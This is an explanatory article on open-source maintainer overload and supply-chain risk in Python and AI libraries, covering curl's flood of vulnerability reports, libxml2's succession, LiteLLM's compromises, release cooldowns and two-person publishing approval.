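Most Python packages list a contact address, but nobody knows how many of these reach someone who answers. *Analyzing the Availability of E-Mail Addresses for PyPI Libraries* (Tsakpinis and Pretschner, 2026) checked 754,413 packages in April 2026 and found that 79.1 per cent had at least one valid email address on PyPI or GitHub. Among the 754 packages that others depend on most, the share was 95.8 per cent.

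"Valid" meant that the address was correctly written and its domain existed. The researchers didn't test whether anyone replied, though an address can easily stay valid after a maintainer loses interest in the project. They also accepted a security policy file as a contact channel. The share of packages with an address that someone reads must therefore be below 79.1 per cent.

Researchers found 33,169 email address entries on PyPI with domains that didn't work. If such a domain is free to register, a stranger could buy it and receive private vulnerability reports meant for the maintainer. PyPI's checks on expired domains protect the account from a password reset, but they don't stop a security researcher from writing to the old address.

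### Why delay grows suddenly

Suppose Asha can clear four reports a week on average. The simplest standard model of a queue gives the average time from a report's arrival to its resolution:

*W* = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

Here *μ* is the number of reports she can clear in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals a week | Capacity a week | Average time to resolution | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
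| 3 | 4 | 1 week | 3 |
| 3.8 | 4 | 5 weeks | 19 |
| 4 or more | 4 | No limit | Keeps growing |
| 3.8 | 8 | About a quarter of a week | About 1 |

From the first row to the second, reports arrive 27 per cent more often and the delay becomes five times as long. At three reports a week, Asha has a quarter of her capacity free to catch up after a bad week, but at 3.8 she has only a twentieth. She can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

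The last row assumes that one person works twice as fast. If a second maintainer who works as fast as Asha joins instead, and they work on separate reports, the average is about a third of a week, because each report still takes as long as before once someone starts on it.

The formula assumes that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary randomly, with many short and a few very long. It also assumes that Asha handles reports one at a time in order of arrival, drops none and takes no time off. Reports that arrive in batches make the delay longer. Handling the serious ones first protects users better than the average delay suggests. The formula also leaves out the wait for the next release.

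When a maintainer is working near capacity, a holiday creates a backlog that takes a long time to clear. If Asha took four weeks off while 3.8 reports arrived each week, she would come back to about 15 extra reports. With spare capacity of 0.2 reports a week, she would need 76 weeks to clear them. At three arrivals a week, she would need 12 weeks. A second maintainer could just about keep up alone while she was away.

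### What curl's maintainers have faced

Much of curl's problem in 2025 was worthless reports written with AI tools, which someone still had to read. These became so frequent that the project ended its rewards for finding flaws on 1 February 2026, as Stenberg explained in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). From March the reports were much better, and there were about twice as many as in 2025. Of these, 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before AI tools. Junk reports remained a problem elsewhere. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) reported in May that an OpenSSF working group was collecting advice and policy templates to help maintainers deal with them.

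Better reports still take time to assess, and when only 15 or 16 per cent identify a vulnerability, the team has to assess six or seven to find one. In September 2025 it was receiving three or four reports a week. By April 2026 one was arriving every 20 hours, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April. On 14 May the team received 18 within 24 hours, as many as in two months of 2024, according to his email of 18 May. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

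Stenberg (2026) then announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, even in an emergency. Customers with paid support contracts kept full service. The team also postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for the reports it expected in August.

The break didn't end the overload. The October release fixed 24 published vulnerabilities, and the team had to pause work on new reports for a few days to get it out. Stenberg also wrote in his email of 16 October that Daniel Gustafsson, one of the seven people on the 2025 team, had stepped down. About ten new reports arrived each day over the next several days, according to the email of 24 October.

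Because of that, curl has required people since 26 October to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. These make up more than 90 per cent of submissions. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepted that this gives attackers a slightly longer opportunity and doesn't reduce the work that each report needs, but he hoped more people would share that work. He also explained that curl can't just ignore minor flaws, because if it refuses to issue a CVE for a real one, the reporter can appeal and someone else will issue it.

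In an April discussion on an Openwall mailing list, Greg (2026) argued that giving up secrecy wouldn't reduce the workload or produce fixes, and would only interrupt people more often. curl's experience is too short to settle this. In an email of 21 November, Stenberg counted only eight new reports that week, none of them a real vulnerability, and described newcomers picking up public issues and sending fixes. But the number of reports could have fallen for other reasons.

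A single sender can now deliver weeks of work at once. On 5 November, curl received an email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's free scanning service, which a curl maintainer had asked to join (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. Stenberg called the last one completely wrong. Another 25 findings came in early December. With 19 CVEs already waiting for the 9 December release, the team put off the new batch until afterwards, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December.

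Users do benefit from this scanning. Stenberg mentioned in his email of 14 November that Anthropic had earlier found a high-severity flaw in curl. Attackers can run similar tools. How much work a report creates for maintainers depends largely on how much checking the sender does first. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

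AI libraries have similar shortages. When someone offered to arrange a security audit of vLLM, a project member replied that vLLM most needed people to help address the issues (Derek_OSTIF, in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*). In January 2026, llama.cpp's maintainers approved a change that ngxson (2026) had proposed in *security* to narrow what they count as a vulnerability. A narrower definition reduces the number of reports without making the software safer, so users should check that the policy covers the way they run it. Researchers have kept finding flaws in llama.cpp, including the ten in Cyera's *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*.

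### How libxml2 lost its maintainer and found two more

libxml2 reads XML, a common format for structured text, and a great deal of other software depends on it. Nick Wellnhofer, its sole maintainer, had come to see security reports as unpaid work with little benefit to users. The Linux news site LWN described the hours that a single report could take, between fixing the bug, writing to the researcher and publishing a release. Wellnhofer decided to treat security flaws like any other bug, making them public at once and fixing them when he had time. curl later adopted part of the same policy with a much larger team.

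In September 2025 he announced that he was leaving and promised to fix new breakages in the latest version until the end of the year (nwellnhof, *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*). The repository later carried a warning that the project was unmaintained and had known security issues, and that it was "foolish to use this software to process untrusted data" (quoted in Linuxiac, *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down*).

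Iván Chavero (2025) told PostgreSQL's developers that he and Daniel Garcia Moreno had been libxml2's maintainers since 9 December, only about twelve weeks after the announcement. The "unmaintained" warning was gone a day later.

Wellnhofer's early notice probably helped. The new maintainer of libxslt, a related library, replied with an offer to look after libxml2 too, and asked him how parts of the recently changed code worked. Such questions are much easier to discuss before the old maintainer has gone. Wellnhofer had earlier given up libxslt as well, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever maintain it again, so even a maintainer can misjudge the chance of finding a successor. A less widely used library might have waited much longer for one. Having two new maintainers also doesn't show how quickly the project now fixes flaws.

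### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

In April 2026, between its two supply-chain compromises, LiteLLM disclosed a critical flaw in its own code. The program copied text from incoming requests straight into a database query, so anyone who could reach a LiteLLM server could try to read its database, including the stored keys for AI companies, without logging in. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw.

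The often-repeated figure that attackers exploited this flaw within 36 hours comes from the security company Sysdig. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026) records the first attempt 36 hours and 7 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's global advisory database on 24 April. But the first public notice was the advisory LiteLLM published on its own repository on 20 April, five days and seven hours before the attempt.

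Automated alerts draw on the global database, so teams that relied on them had a day and a half to upgrade before the first attack Sysdig observed, while anyone watching LiteLLM's own page had more than five days. The first attack may have come earlier, since Sysdig sees only some of the internet's traffic.

Press coverage made the attack sound more successful than the evidence shows. SecurityWeek wrote that attackers had exploited the flaw to access database tables. Clark saw someone try to read the three tables that hold the most valuable secrets, but saw no use of stolen keys and called the activity an attempt, not a confirmed compromise. Clark suspected that the attacker, who knew the tables' exact names, had read LiteLLM's public code beforehand or had help from an AI model.

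One case can't show how quickly attackers usually exploit a flaw. Clark mentions a faster attack on marimo, a tool for writing Python notebooks, whereas the TGI flaw published in July was not known to have been exploited more than four months later. It is still sensible to plan for an attack within days. A five-week wait for a fix may do little harm while a flaw is secret, but it is far too long once the details are public. Teams that normally wait a few days before installing new versions should make an exception for urgent security fixes.

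### Can AI agents let one person maintain more?

Ben Balter's experience suggests that AI agents can help a maintainer get more done. He wrote WP Document Revisions, a plug-in that manages documents on WordPress sites, as a student in 2011, and it now runs on more than 2,000 sites. He made seven commits in 2023 and four in 2024, and the plug-in once went 14 months without a release. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) counted 756 commits in 2026 up to 7 November, 478 of them by AI agents working for him. He says he reads every change carefully and that review takes minutes instead of evenings.

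This is good evidence that agents can help revive a neglected project, but Balter also had help from Neil James, a volunteer since 2017, who made another 138 of the commits. Balter's figures count changes, not how quickly the project resolves vulnerability reports. The project is also a WordPress plug-in, which is far easier to test than software that trains models across hundreds of processors.

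Controlled evidence is scarcer and older. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the 19 per cent figure is a poor guide to 2026, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about maintainers' own estimates of their speed.

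Agents also create more work to review. *You will be busier by a lot* (Biberovic, 2026) reports that Jorge Castro of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, who uses agents to run the Linux system Bluefin, expects maintainers to be busier because they ship faster. Both accounts can be true under the queue formula. If agents double Asha's capacity from 4 reports a week to 8, but other people's agents raise arrivals from 3.8 to 7.8, the average delay is still five weeks.

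Whether agents reduce concentration depends on who uses them. A maintainer who does everything with agents may handle twice the work and still be the only person who understands the project. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, believes AI is speeding maintainers up, but also notes that a growing number of them no longer accept outside proposals, which shuts out possible successors.

curl has gone the other way. By 21 November it had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and many of them had help from AI. Five newcomers were among the 14 people with at least ten commits that year. Stenberg welcomes this, but he now spends more of his time on review and suspects that some contributors don't understand what their agents wrote. In October curl limited each person to two open proposals at a time.

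### Steps that still need a trusted person

An agent can reproduce a flaw, write a patch and a test, and draft the notice, but someone who knows the project should still confirm the result. The scanner labelled all 45 of its findings in curl as vulnerabilities, and the team disagreed with that label for 40 of them, mostly because they were ordinary bugs. Following the advice in the one finding Stenberg called completely wrong would have created the vulnerability it described.

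Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a person still has to answer for accepting each change to software that other people run. In RedMonk's video *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), which Red Hat sponsored, Red Hat manager Jason Brooks argues that writing code may now take almost no effort, but getting another person to accept it still takes a lot. At curl, AI tools help review contributions, and a maintainer approves every one.

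Someone with authority also needs to publish the release and choose when to announce the flaw. Giving an agent the power to publish would save time when people are away, but it would add another credential for attackers to steal. An agent could reproduce a flaw in Shardline's scheduler and prepare a patch while Asha is on holiday, but Shardline's users would still have to wait for her to approve the patch and for Ben to publish it.

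## How to decide whether to rely on a concentrated project

An organisation that refused to use any project with a single maintainer or a dominant company would have to give up most of the AI libraries described so far. It is more practical to find the few libraries whose failure would do serious harm, and to limit that harm in advance. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every direct and indirect dependency.
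2. Rank them by what a bad release could reach.
3. Measure concentration for the top few.
4. Estimate what it would cost to replace each of those.
5. Choose protections, or choose a different library.

### Listing what is installed

The dependency list should come from the machines that run the software, because a project's configuration file usually names only its direct dependencies. *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) found that a cloud-software package called cdk-sns-notify brings in 49 dependencies nested 22 levels deep. It also checked 378,573 PyPI packages against 67 known flaws and found that about 37 per cent allowed a vulnerable version of some dependency. Python's installer normally picks a newer version but can keep an old one that is already installed, so the list needs exact version numbers.

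Build tools and scanners belong on the list too. Attackers got the token they used in March through Trivy, a scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline.

### Why reach comes before the bus factor

A library's reach is everything malicious code in one of its releases could get at, such as access keys, private data and other machines. Reach depends mainly on where the library is installed. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that October's malicious release ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* explains that Python automatically runs code from certain files that a package can add during installation. A malicious release of a library that only multiplies matrices can therefore steal every key that its user's account can read.

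In an example with invented figures, a one-person library has a 10 per cent chance of a malicious release in a year, and such a release would cost $10,000 where the library runs. The expected loss is $1,000. A company-backed gateway has only a 1 per cent chance, but a malicious release would expose every model key and cost $3 million, so the expected loss is $30,000. The gateway deserves attention first, even though an attack on it is only a tenth as likely.

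It is easiest to rank the places where software runs, including developers' laptops and build servers, and then look at the packages in each. If a package turns malicious, it has much the same reach as any other package in the same place, so protections such as restricted keys should cover the whole machine. But attackers can more easily exploit accidental flaws in packages that handle requests from outside. Detailed measurements can be limited to those packages and the ones that would be hardest to replace.

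For those few projects, the organisation needs to know the bus factor, the host company's share of the work, the publishing threshold and the response record. The response record covers how quickly the project has fixed flaws and withdrawn bad releases, and any signs of abandonment.

### Estimating the cost of replacement

Counting the places where a product calls a library gives a rough idea of the work needed to replace it, but a short trial is more reliable. An engineer can spend two days replacing the library in one small part of the product, then use the result to estimate the work for the rest. The estimate should include converting stored data, retesting and retraining staff.

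The time needed to replace a library matters as much as the money. Users of MXNet and TGI had about three months' warning that maintenance would end, and TorchServe's users had none. If a replacement would take longer than three months, the organisation should prepare for it while the library is still well maintained.

### Three libraries and three decisions

Suppose a company sends its customers' requests to AI models through LiteLLM and trains its own models with PyTorch. It also speeds up one calculation with Tilewright, an invented library of fast GPU routines that one person, Mina, maintains. The values below are assumptions that the company would need to check.

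| | LiteLLM | PyTorch | Tilewright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Keys for every AI provider, and customers' requests | Training data and unreleased models | One isolated job with no keys or network access |
| Bus factor | 4 (assumed) | 43, up to 2022 | 1 |
| Host's share of all commits | 80% (assumed) | About 78%, up to 2022 | No host |
| Publishing threshold | 1 in October 2026 | 1 (assumed) | 1 |
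| Response record | Withdrew October's release within three hours | Fixes serious flaws within weeks (assumed) | Mina answered the last two bug reports within three weeks |
| Replacement cost | 3 engineer-weeks (assumed) | 18 engineer-months (assumed) | 1 engineer-week |
| Decision | Use it with restricted keys and a tested replacement | Rely on it and help to maintain it | Use it for that job only, with a slower fallback |

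LiteLLM has the greatest reach because, as PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) notes, its server keeps all the providers' keys in one database. LiteLLM has done a good deal to improve its response record. It says it pays for reports of serious flaws, has brought in outside security firms and has applied at least one fix to several older versions as well as the newest. None of this stops an attacker who has stolen an owner's token, so a company that uses LiteLLM should limit what the gateway can reach. LiteLLM is fairly easy to replace because it accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which many other tools also accept. A company that uses only one AI provider could do without a gateway.

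PyTorch would be much harder to leave. Replacing it would take six engineers three months, and the company would probably move to another framework that also depends heavily on one company. Dozens of people know the code, so PyTorch is unlikely to lose its maintainers suddenly. The company would get more for its money by having an engineer learn the parts it depends on and contribute fixes than by switching. It should still protect its training machines from a malicious release.

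Tilewright matters least, even though it looks worst on bus factor, because the company can switch to PyTorch's own slower routines within a week if Mina stops work. The job runs in isolation, so a malicious release can't steal keys, but it could still produce wrong results. The company should therefore regularly check a sample of results against the slower routines' output. The decision would change if someone installed Tilewright on the gateway's server, because a malicious release could then reach the same keys as LiteLLM, and the extra speed would hardly justify that risk.

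### What an average can hide

Averaging a table like this into one score for each library can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a buyer gives a gateway 10 out of 10 for recent activity, 9 for answering issues, 9 for code review, 8 for its number of core developers and 8 for fixing flaws. Anyone who steals one token can publish a release, so the gateway gets 0 for publishing control. Its average is 44 ÷ 6, or 7.3, which ranks it above a rival that scores 7 on everything.

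Changing the weights only shifts the problem to other projects. If publishing control counts for half of the total, the first gateway's score falls to 4.4. But an abandoned library with excellent publishing control and 0 for everything else would score 5.0 and rank above it.

Published scores can leave out publishing control. *MALTA* doesn't measure it, so the theft of an owner's token wouldn't lower a project's score, and the score could rise if the thief added commits.

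A composite score is useful for deciding the order in which to check hundreds of low-reach packages. For the top few, a minimum standard for each measure works better. For example, any library that can read valuable keys and has a publishing threshold of 1 needs restricted keys, however well it scores on the other measures.

### Limiting the damage from a bad release

Fixing the version stops an automatic update from bringing in a malicious release. The files behind a version number can still change, so the organisation should also record a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents. The installer recalculates it and rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI bans adding files to releases more than 14 days old, which makes it harder for an attacker to add malicious files to an existing version, and SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain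 attacks* (2026) reports no confirmed case of this on PyPI.

Container images need checksums even more, because a project can move a tag from one image to another. During the October attack, people who downloaded LiteLLM's image by its "main-stable" tag received the malicious one, according to PyTorchKR.

Pinning only direct dependencies to exact versions can increase a project's exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates on npm and found this effect in projects with at least 498 dependencies, which made up 26 per cent of the GitHub repositories studied. The paper attributes this to the way npm chooses versions, so Python projects may not have the same problem. A lock file avoids the problem by recording the exact version of every dependency, direct and indirect, but it protects only the application that uses it, since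 a library can't pass its lock file on to its users. It also keeps known flaws in place until someone updates it, and a checksum doesn't detect a file that was already malicious when the checksum was recorded.

An internal copy of approved packages keeps installation working if an owner withdraws a package, as happened with left-pad. But it can keep malicious packages that the public registry has deleted. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500 malicious packages in major mirrors (public copies) of PyPI. Someone needs to remove malicious packages from the internal copy when PyPI does, and find the machines that have already installed them.

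Restricting the gateway's credentials and network access can limit the damage if the company installs a malicious release. It can give the gateway a separate key for each provider, with a low spending limit and access only to the models it needs. The company can also block the server's connections to everything except those providers and its own systems. Malware could still read customers' requests as they pass through and misuse each key up to its spending limit.

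### Preparing for the end of maintenance

A company can make a library easier to replace by writing a small module that calls it and having the rest of the product use only that module. Switching libraries then means rewriting one module, although differences in behaviour can still cause trouble. Sending 1 per cent of traffic through an alternative library reveals many of those differences early. The alternative should have a different ultimate owner, because otherwise one company's decision could end both libraries.

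Sometimes a product can avoid a dependency completely. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly over the web instead of using that package.

If no good alternative exists, the company can practice forking the project. An engineer copies the source code, fixes a small bug, runs the tests, builds a release and installs it from the internal registry. The exercise often reveals missing build instructions or a test that needs special hardware. It doesn't show that the engineer could fix a difficult bug, and the company would have to keep fixing new bugs for as long as it used the fork.

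Paid support can provide a named contact and an agreed response time. curl's paying customers kept full service during the project's month without vulnerability reports, and LiteLLM customers on the private enterprise release escaped the October attack. But if the supplier is also the host company, support and maintenance may end together. A contract also doesn't remove any legal duty the buyer has to its own customers.

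Contributing directly takes longer but gives the company someone who knows the code. An employee learns more from spending a few hours a week on reviews and difficult bugs than from adding one large feature. Contributing doesn't raise the publishing threshold, though, and the company loses the knowledge if that employee leaves.

### How long to wait before installing a new release

A waiting period, often called a cooldown, blocks new releases until they reach a set age, in the hope that someone else will discover a malicious release first.

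There is good evidence that waiting before installing a new release protects against hijacked popular packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI. The attackers published 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day wait would have kept out 40, as many as a seven-day wait, because the longest known time online was two and a half days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

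Other reviews suggest that some attacks last longer. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that only eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week.

These reviews can include only attacks that somebody discovered, and discovery can take years. Toda and Mori mention a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or fewer than 30 a day, so few people could have noticed. A waiting period may therefore protect users of a popular gateway better than users of a small GPU library.

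GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that waiting to install a new release does little against hidden backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. It is right about hidden backdoors. Waiting a week would not have kept out the XZ backdoor or event-stream's malicious code, which both went unnoticed for more than a month. But waiting sometimes helps against compromised build systems. Even a one-day wait would have kept out LiteLLM's October release, which came from a compromised pipeline.

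Waiting to install a release also depends on other people installing it sooner. Researchers found LiteLLM's March malware because it crashed a computer, and if everyone had waited a week, that crash might have come a week later. Automated scanners would still catch some attacks, because they can examine a release before anyone installs it. Most projects weren't waiting anyway. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026, most often seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default for ordinary updates, so more users will now wait.

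### What waiting costs

A waiting period delays useful releases far more often than malicious ones. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that a company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. Every download Jurković checked was an ordinary release.

The more serious drawback of waiting is a late security fix. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting is effective and points out that users often need to install security fixes promptly. Many already install them late, though. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java packages, found that projects with no sign of using Dependabot took a median of 110.6 days to adopt a security release. The median was 10.4 days for projects that had set up Dependabot to propose all new versions.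 Waiting another week could lengthen the second group's delay by two-thirds, but it makes little difference to the first group.

LiteLLM's database flaw in April shows how much the length of the wait can matter. LiteLLM released the fix before announcing the flaw on 20 April, and the first attack that Sysdig saw came five days and seven hours after the announcement. Even if the fix had come out with the announcement, a three-day wait would have ended more than two days before that attack. A seven-day wait could have left the server exposed for up to 41 hours after the attack.

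Three days is therefore a reasonable default for a server that outsiders can reach, and seven for software they can't. But three days can still be too long, since attackers exploited the PHP2Shell flaws in the PHP programming language within hours of the fix, according to Real Python.

### When to skip the wait

A team should skip the wait when all of these are true:

1. A security notice shows that the installed version has the flaw and that the new release fixes it.
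2. An attacker could exploit the flaw in the way the team runs the software, or attackers are already exploiting it elsewhere.
3. Someone outside the project, such as a reviewed vulnerability database or a known security company, has confirmed the flaw and the fixed version.
4. A second person on the team has compared the release with the project's repository and approved it.

The team should then install the release first on a test machine that has no real keys. Confirmation from outside the project matters because someone who has taken it over could publish a false security notice beside a malicious release. If confirmation is slow, the team can block outside access to the affected server or switch off the vulnerable feature. If it can do neither and attacks have begun, leaving the server exposed is usually riskier than installing an unconfirmed release.

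A team that exempts a package from a security rule should exempt only one exact version. Santos-Grueiro describes an optional rule in pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, that blocks a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for an earlier release. The rule blocks semver 6.3.1, a genuine security fix that a maintainer published by hand, and axios 0.30.3, a genuine release of a library for sending web requests. A team that responded by exempting every version of axios would also have let in 0.30.4, which came from an attacker. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that exempted whole packages from the rule.

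Some tools can lift the wait automatically when a security advisory appears. Nesbitt's *Package Manager Trends* (2026) lists three, including Dependabot. These tools can't react until the advisory reaches the database they read, so someone should follow the security pages of the few libraries with the greatest reach. That person should also be ready to act quickly on LiteLLM's worst flaws. LiteLLM (2026) announced after the October attack that it now releases those fixes to a private registry first, because a public patch can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Users without access to that registry get the fix only when attackers can study it too.

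A waiting period can also fail without anyone noticing. In May 2026 a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release. The repository had a seven-day wait, but its version of pnpm was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it (Nesbitt, 2026, *Unfinished Work in Package Security*). Tanaka and colleagues found another repository where the setting had the wrong name and so delayed nothing. A team can test its own waiting period by trying to install a harmless package released that day. The installation should fail on both a laptop and a build server.

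## How projects and sponsors can share control safely

When more people can publish a library's releases, one person's absence is less disruptive, but an attacker has more accounts to target. Requiring two people to approve each release can reduce both risks. The rule works only if no one can turn it off alone and no single event can remove or compromise several publishers at once.

### What a second approval does to the odds

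Suppose each publisher has a 2 per cent chance of having a credential stolen in a given year, and a 10 per cent chance of being unreachable when an urgent fix has to go out. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that each publisher's risks are independent of the others'.

With one publisher, the risk of a malicious release is 2 per cent and the risk of the project getting stuck is 10 per cent. With five publishers who can each act alone, a thief needs only one of five credentials, so the risk of a malicious release rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. The project gets stuck only if all five are away, and the risk of that is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

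If two of the five have to approve each release, the thief needs at least two credentials:

1 − 0.98⁵ − (5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴) = 0.38 per cent

This takes away the years in which nobody loses a credential and the years in which exactly one person does. The project now gets stuck if four or five people are away:

(5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.046 per cent

The same method works for other team sizes.

| Publishers | Approvals needed | A thief can publish (per year) | Too few people to publish (per emergency) |
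|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04% | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.38% | 0.046% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.008% | 0.86% |

Having five publishers and requiring two approvals per release lowers both risks compared with having a single publisher. A team of two should be careful with this rule, because either person's absence blocks a release, which nearly doubles the risk of getting stuck. With a third trusted person, both risks fall well below those of a single publisher, so three people and two approvals is a sensible aim for a small library.

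### Owners, shared tools and careless approvals

If one of the five also owns the GitHub organisation and can switch off the approval rule, a thief needs either that owner's credential or two of the other four. The risk rises from 0.38 to 2.2 per cent, slightly higher than with a single publisher. If all five are owners, it returns to 9.6 per cent. At LiteLLM in October, an attacker used an owner's stolen token to switch off the approval rule.

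Thefts can also be linked, for example if all five people run the same scanner or keep their passwords in the same place. Suppose half of each person's 2 per cent risk comes from one event that would expose all five credentials. Each person's risk is still 2 per cent, but the chance that a thief can publish rises to about 1.1 per cent, nearly three times the original figure.

Absences are also linked if the publishers share an employer or a time zone. Even a 1 per cent chance that an emergency falls during a company holiday when all five are away would be more than twenty times the calculated risk.

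The calculation also assumes that the second person would refuse a bad release. Suppose a busy colleague approves half of the releases started by a thief with one credential, without looking. Half of the years in which exactly one credential is stolen then end in a malicious release, and the total risk is 5 per cent. The approver should at least ask the credential's owner, by phone or in a chat that doesn't depend on the same login, whether they meant to start the release.

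### Setting it up in a small project

Shardline could have three publishers if it added Carla, an engineer at another company that uses the library. The following steps are based on past attacks and closures, not on trial results.

1. **Separate review from publishing.** Shardline can have ten reviewers and still have only three publishers. Merging a change shouldn't trigger a release automatically, because everyone who can merge would then be a publisher too.
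2. **Use short-lived publishing credentials.** The release pipeline should publish through PyPI's Trusted Publishers, and the project should delete every older token. Two people should own the registry project and the GitHub organisation, using accounts that they protect with hardware keys and never use for daily work or for creating tokens. An alert should go to all three publishers whenever someone changes an approval rule.
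3. **Name a second emergency contact.** Carla should receive security reports as well as Asha, at an address that belongs to the project. If possible, she should live in a distant time zone. One person should be enough to withdraw a bad release, even though two have to approve a new one, because a mistaken withdrawal is usually easier to undo than a malicious release. Where a registry gives both powers to the same account, the team has to count that account as a publisher.
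4. **Arrange recovery access.** The project should list everything it could get locked out of, including the domain name, the mailbox and the payment card for the test machines. Each owner should keep printed recovery codes away from the phone that produces their login codes. A recovery code is also a credential, so anyone who can open the envelope belongs on the list of people who can publish.
5. **Write down the succession.** One page is enough. It should state who takes over if a maintainer doesn't answer for, say, 30 days, who makes that decision, and which accounts change hands. GitHub lets people name a successor for their public repositories in case they die, but that doesn't cover their PyPI account. A second PyPI owner saves Asha from having to wait a year for the registry to treat the project as abandoned.
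6. **Rehearse.** Once a year, Asha should stay silent for a day while Ben and Carla publish a harmless release and then withdraw it. They should also check that neither can publish alone. A rehearsal will show whether the recovery codes still work, and how long a real emergency would take.

Ben no longer works on Shardline, so he may want to give up his account. He should wait until Carla's first rehearsal has shown that someone else can publish. Until the project finds a third person to replace him, requiring two approvals would leave Asha and Carla with the 19 per cent risk of getting stuck.

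A bigger library may need more help than its maintainers can provide. One option is to put it under a foundation, as Meta did with PyTorch.

### What changed when PyTorch joined a foundation

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The Linux Foundation named AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as founding members of the board. PyTorch (2022) announced that the board would make business decisions, while individual maintainers would keep control of technical ones.

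Meta's employees had made most of the commits until then. In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) examined whether other companies contributed more once Meta no longer governed alone. They identified 4,138 people who contributed between April 2020 and September 2023, 1,402 of them from Meta, and recorded whether each person made a commit each month.

Yue and Nagle measured how much activity changed among contributors from outside companies after the governance change, then subtracted the change among contributors with no known company, whom the new governance should have affected less. They used this difference-in-differences design because ChatGPT came out two months after the governance change and interest in AI grew everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead.

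The share of the outside companies' contributors who committed something in an average month rose from 11.2 per cent before the change to 15.0 per cent afterwards, an increase of 3.9 percentage points. Yue and Nagle call this an increase of about 25 per cent, but they divided by the later level. Dividing by the starting level, as is usual, gives about 35 per cent. The share rose by 0.8 points among contributors without a company, so the difference between the two groups is 3.1 points. The margin of error for that difference runs from roughly a 1-point fall to a 7-point rise, so the average gain could be due to chance.

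The evidence of a gain is much stronger for chip makers. Their contributors' monthly rate rose from 9.9 to about 20 per cent, while the rate at other outside companies fell from about 12 to 11 per cent. (Yue and Nagle give the chip makers' gain as 47 per cent, but the coefficients in their table imply that the rate doubled.) Chip makers made no comparable gain over other companies on TensorFlow, which Google still controlled, so the general boom in AI is an unlikely explanation.

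Yue and Nagle think chip makers had feared being "held up" by Meta. A chip maker can spend years connecting its hardware to PyTorch, and that work loses its value if the company in charge stops supporting the connection. A company that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because it can keep using the public code. Nvidia, whose chips were so widely used that Meta could hardly have dropped them, was the one chip maker whose contributions fell.

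Meta's activity rose in the six months before the announcement, then fell sharply to about or slightly below its earlier level. The fall is statistically significant if the comparison starts a year before the transition, but not if it starts in April 2020. This may be why the 2025 draft calls the decrease "small", while a version of the abstract for *Igniting Innovation* on a Harvard website calls it "significant". Overall, PyTorch gained very little extra participation.

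Yue and Nagle also divided the code into 158 areas and compared work in each during the six months before the transition and the six months after the announcement. Outside companies tended to do less in the areas where Meta did less. If the newcomers had been replacing Meta's engineers, outside companies should have done more there. Many of the Meta employees who left the project around the announcement were experienced maintainers, so PyTorch may have gained people who knew how it connects to hardware while losing some who knew its core.

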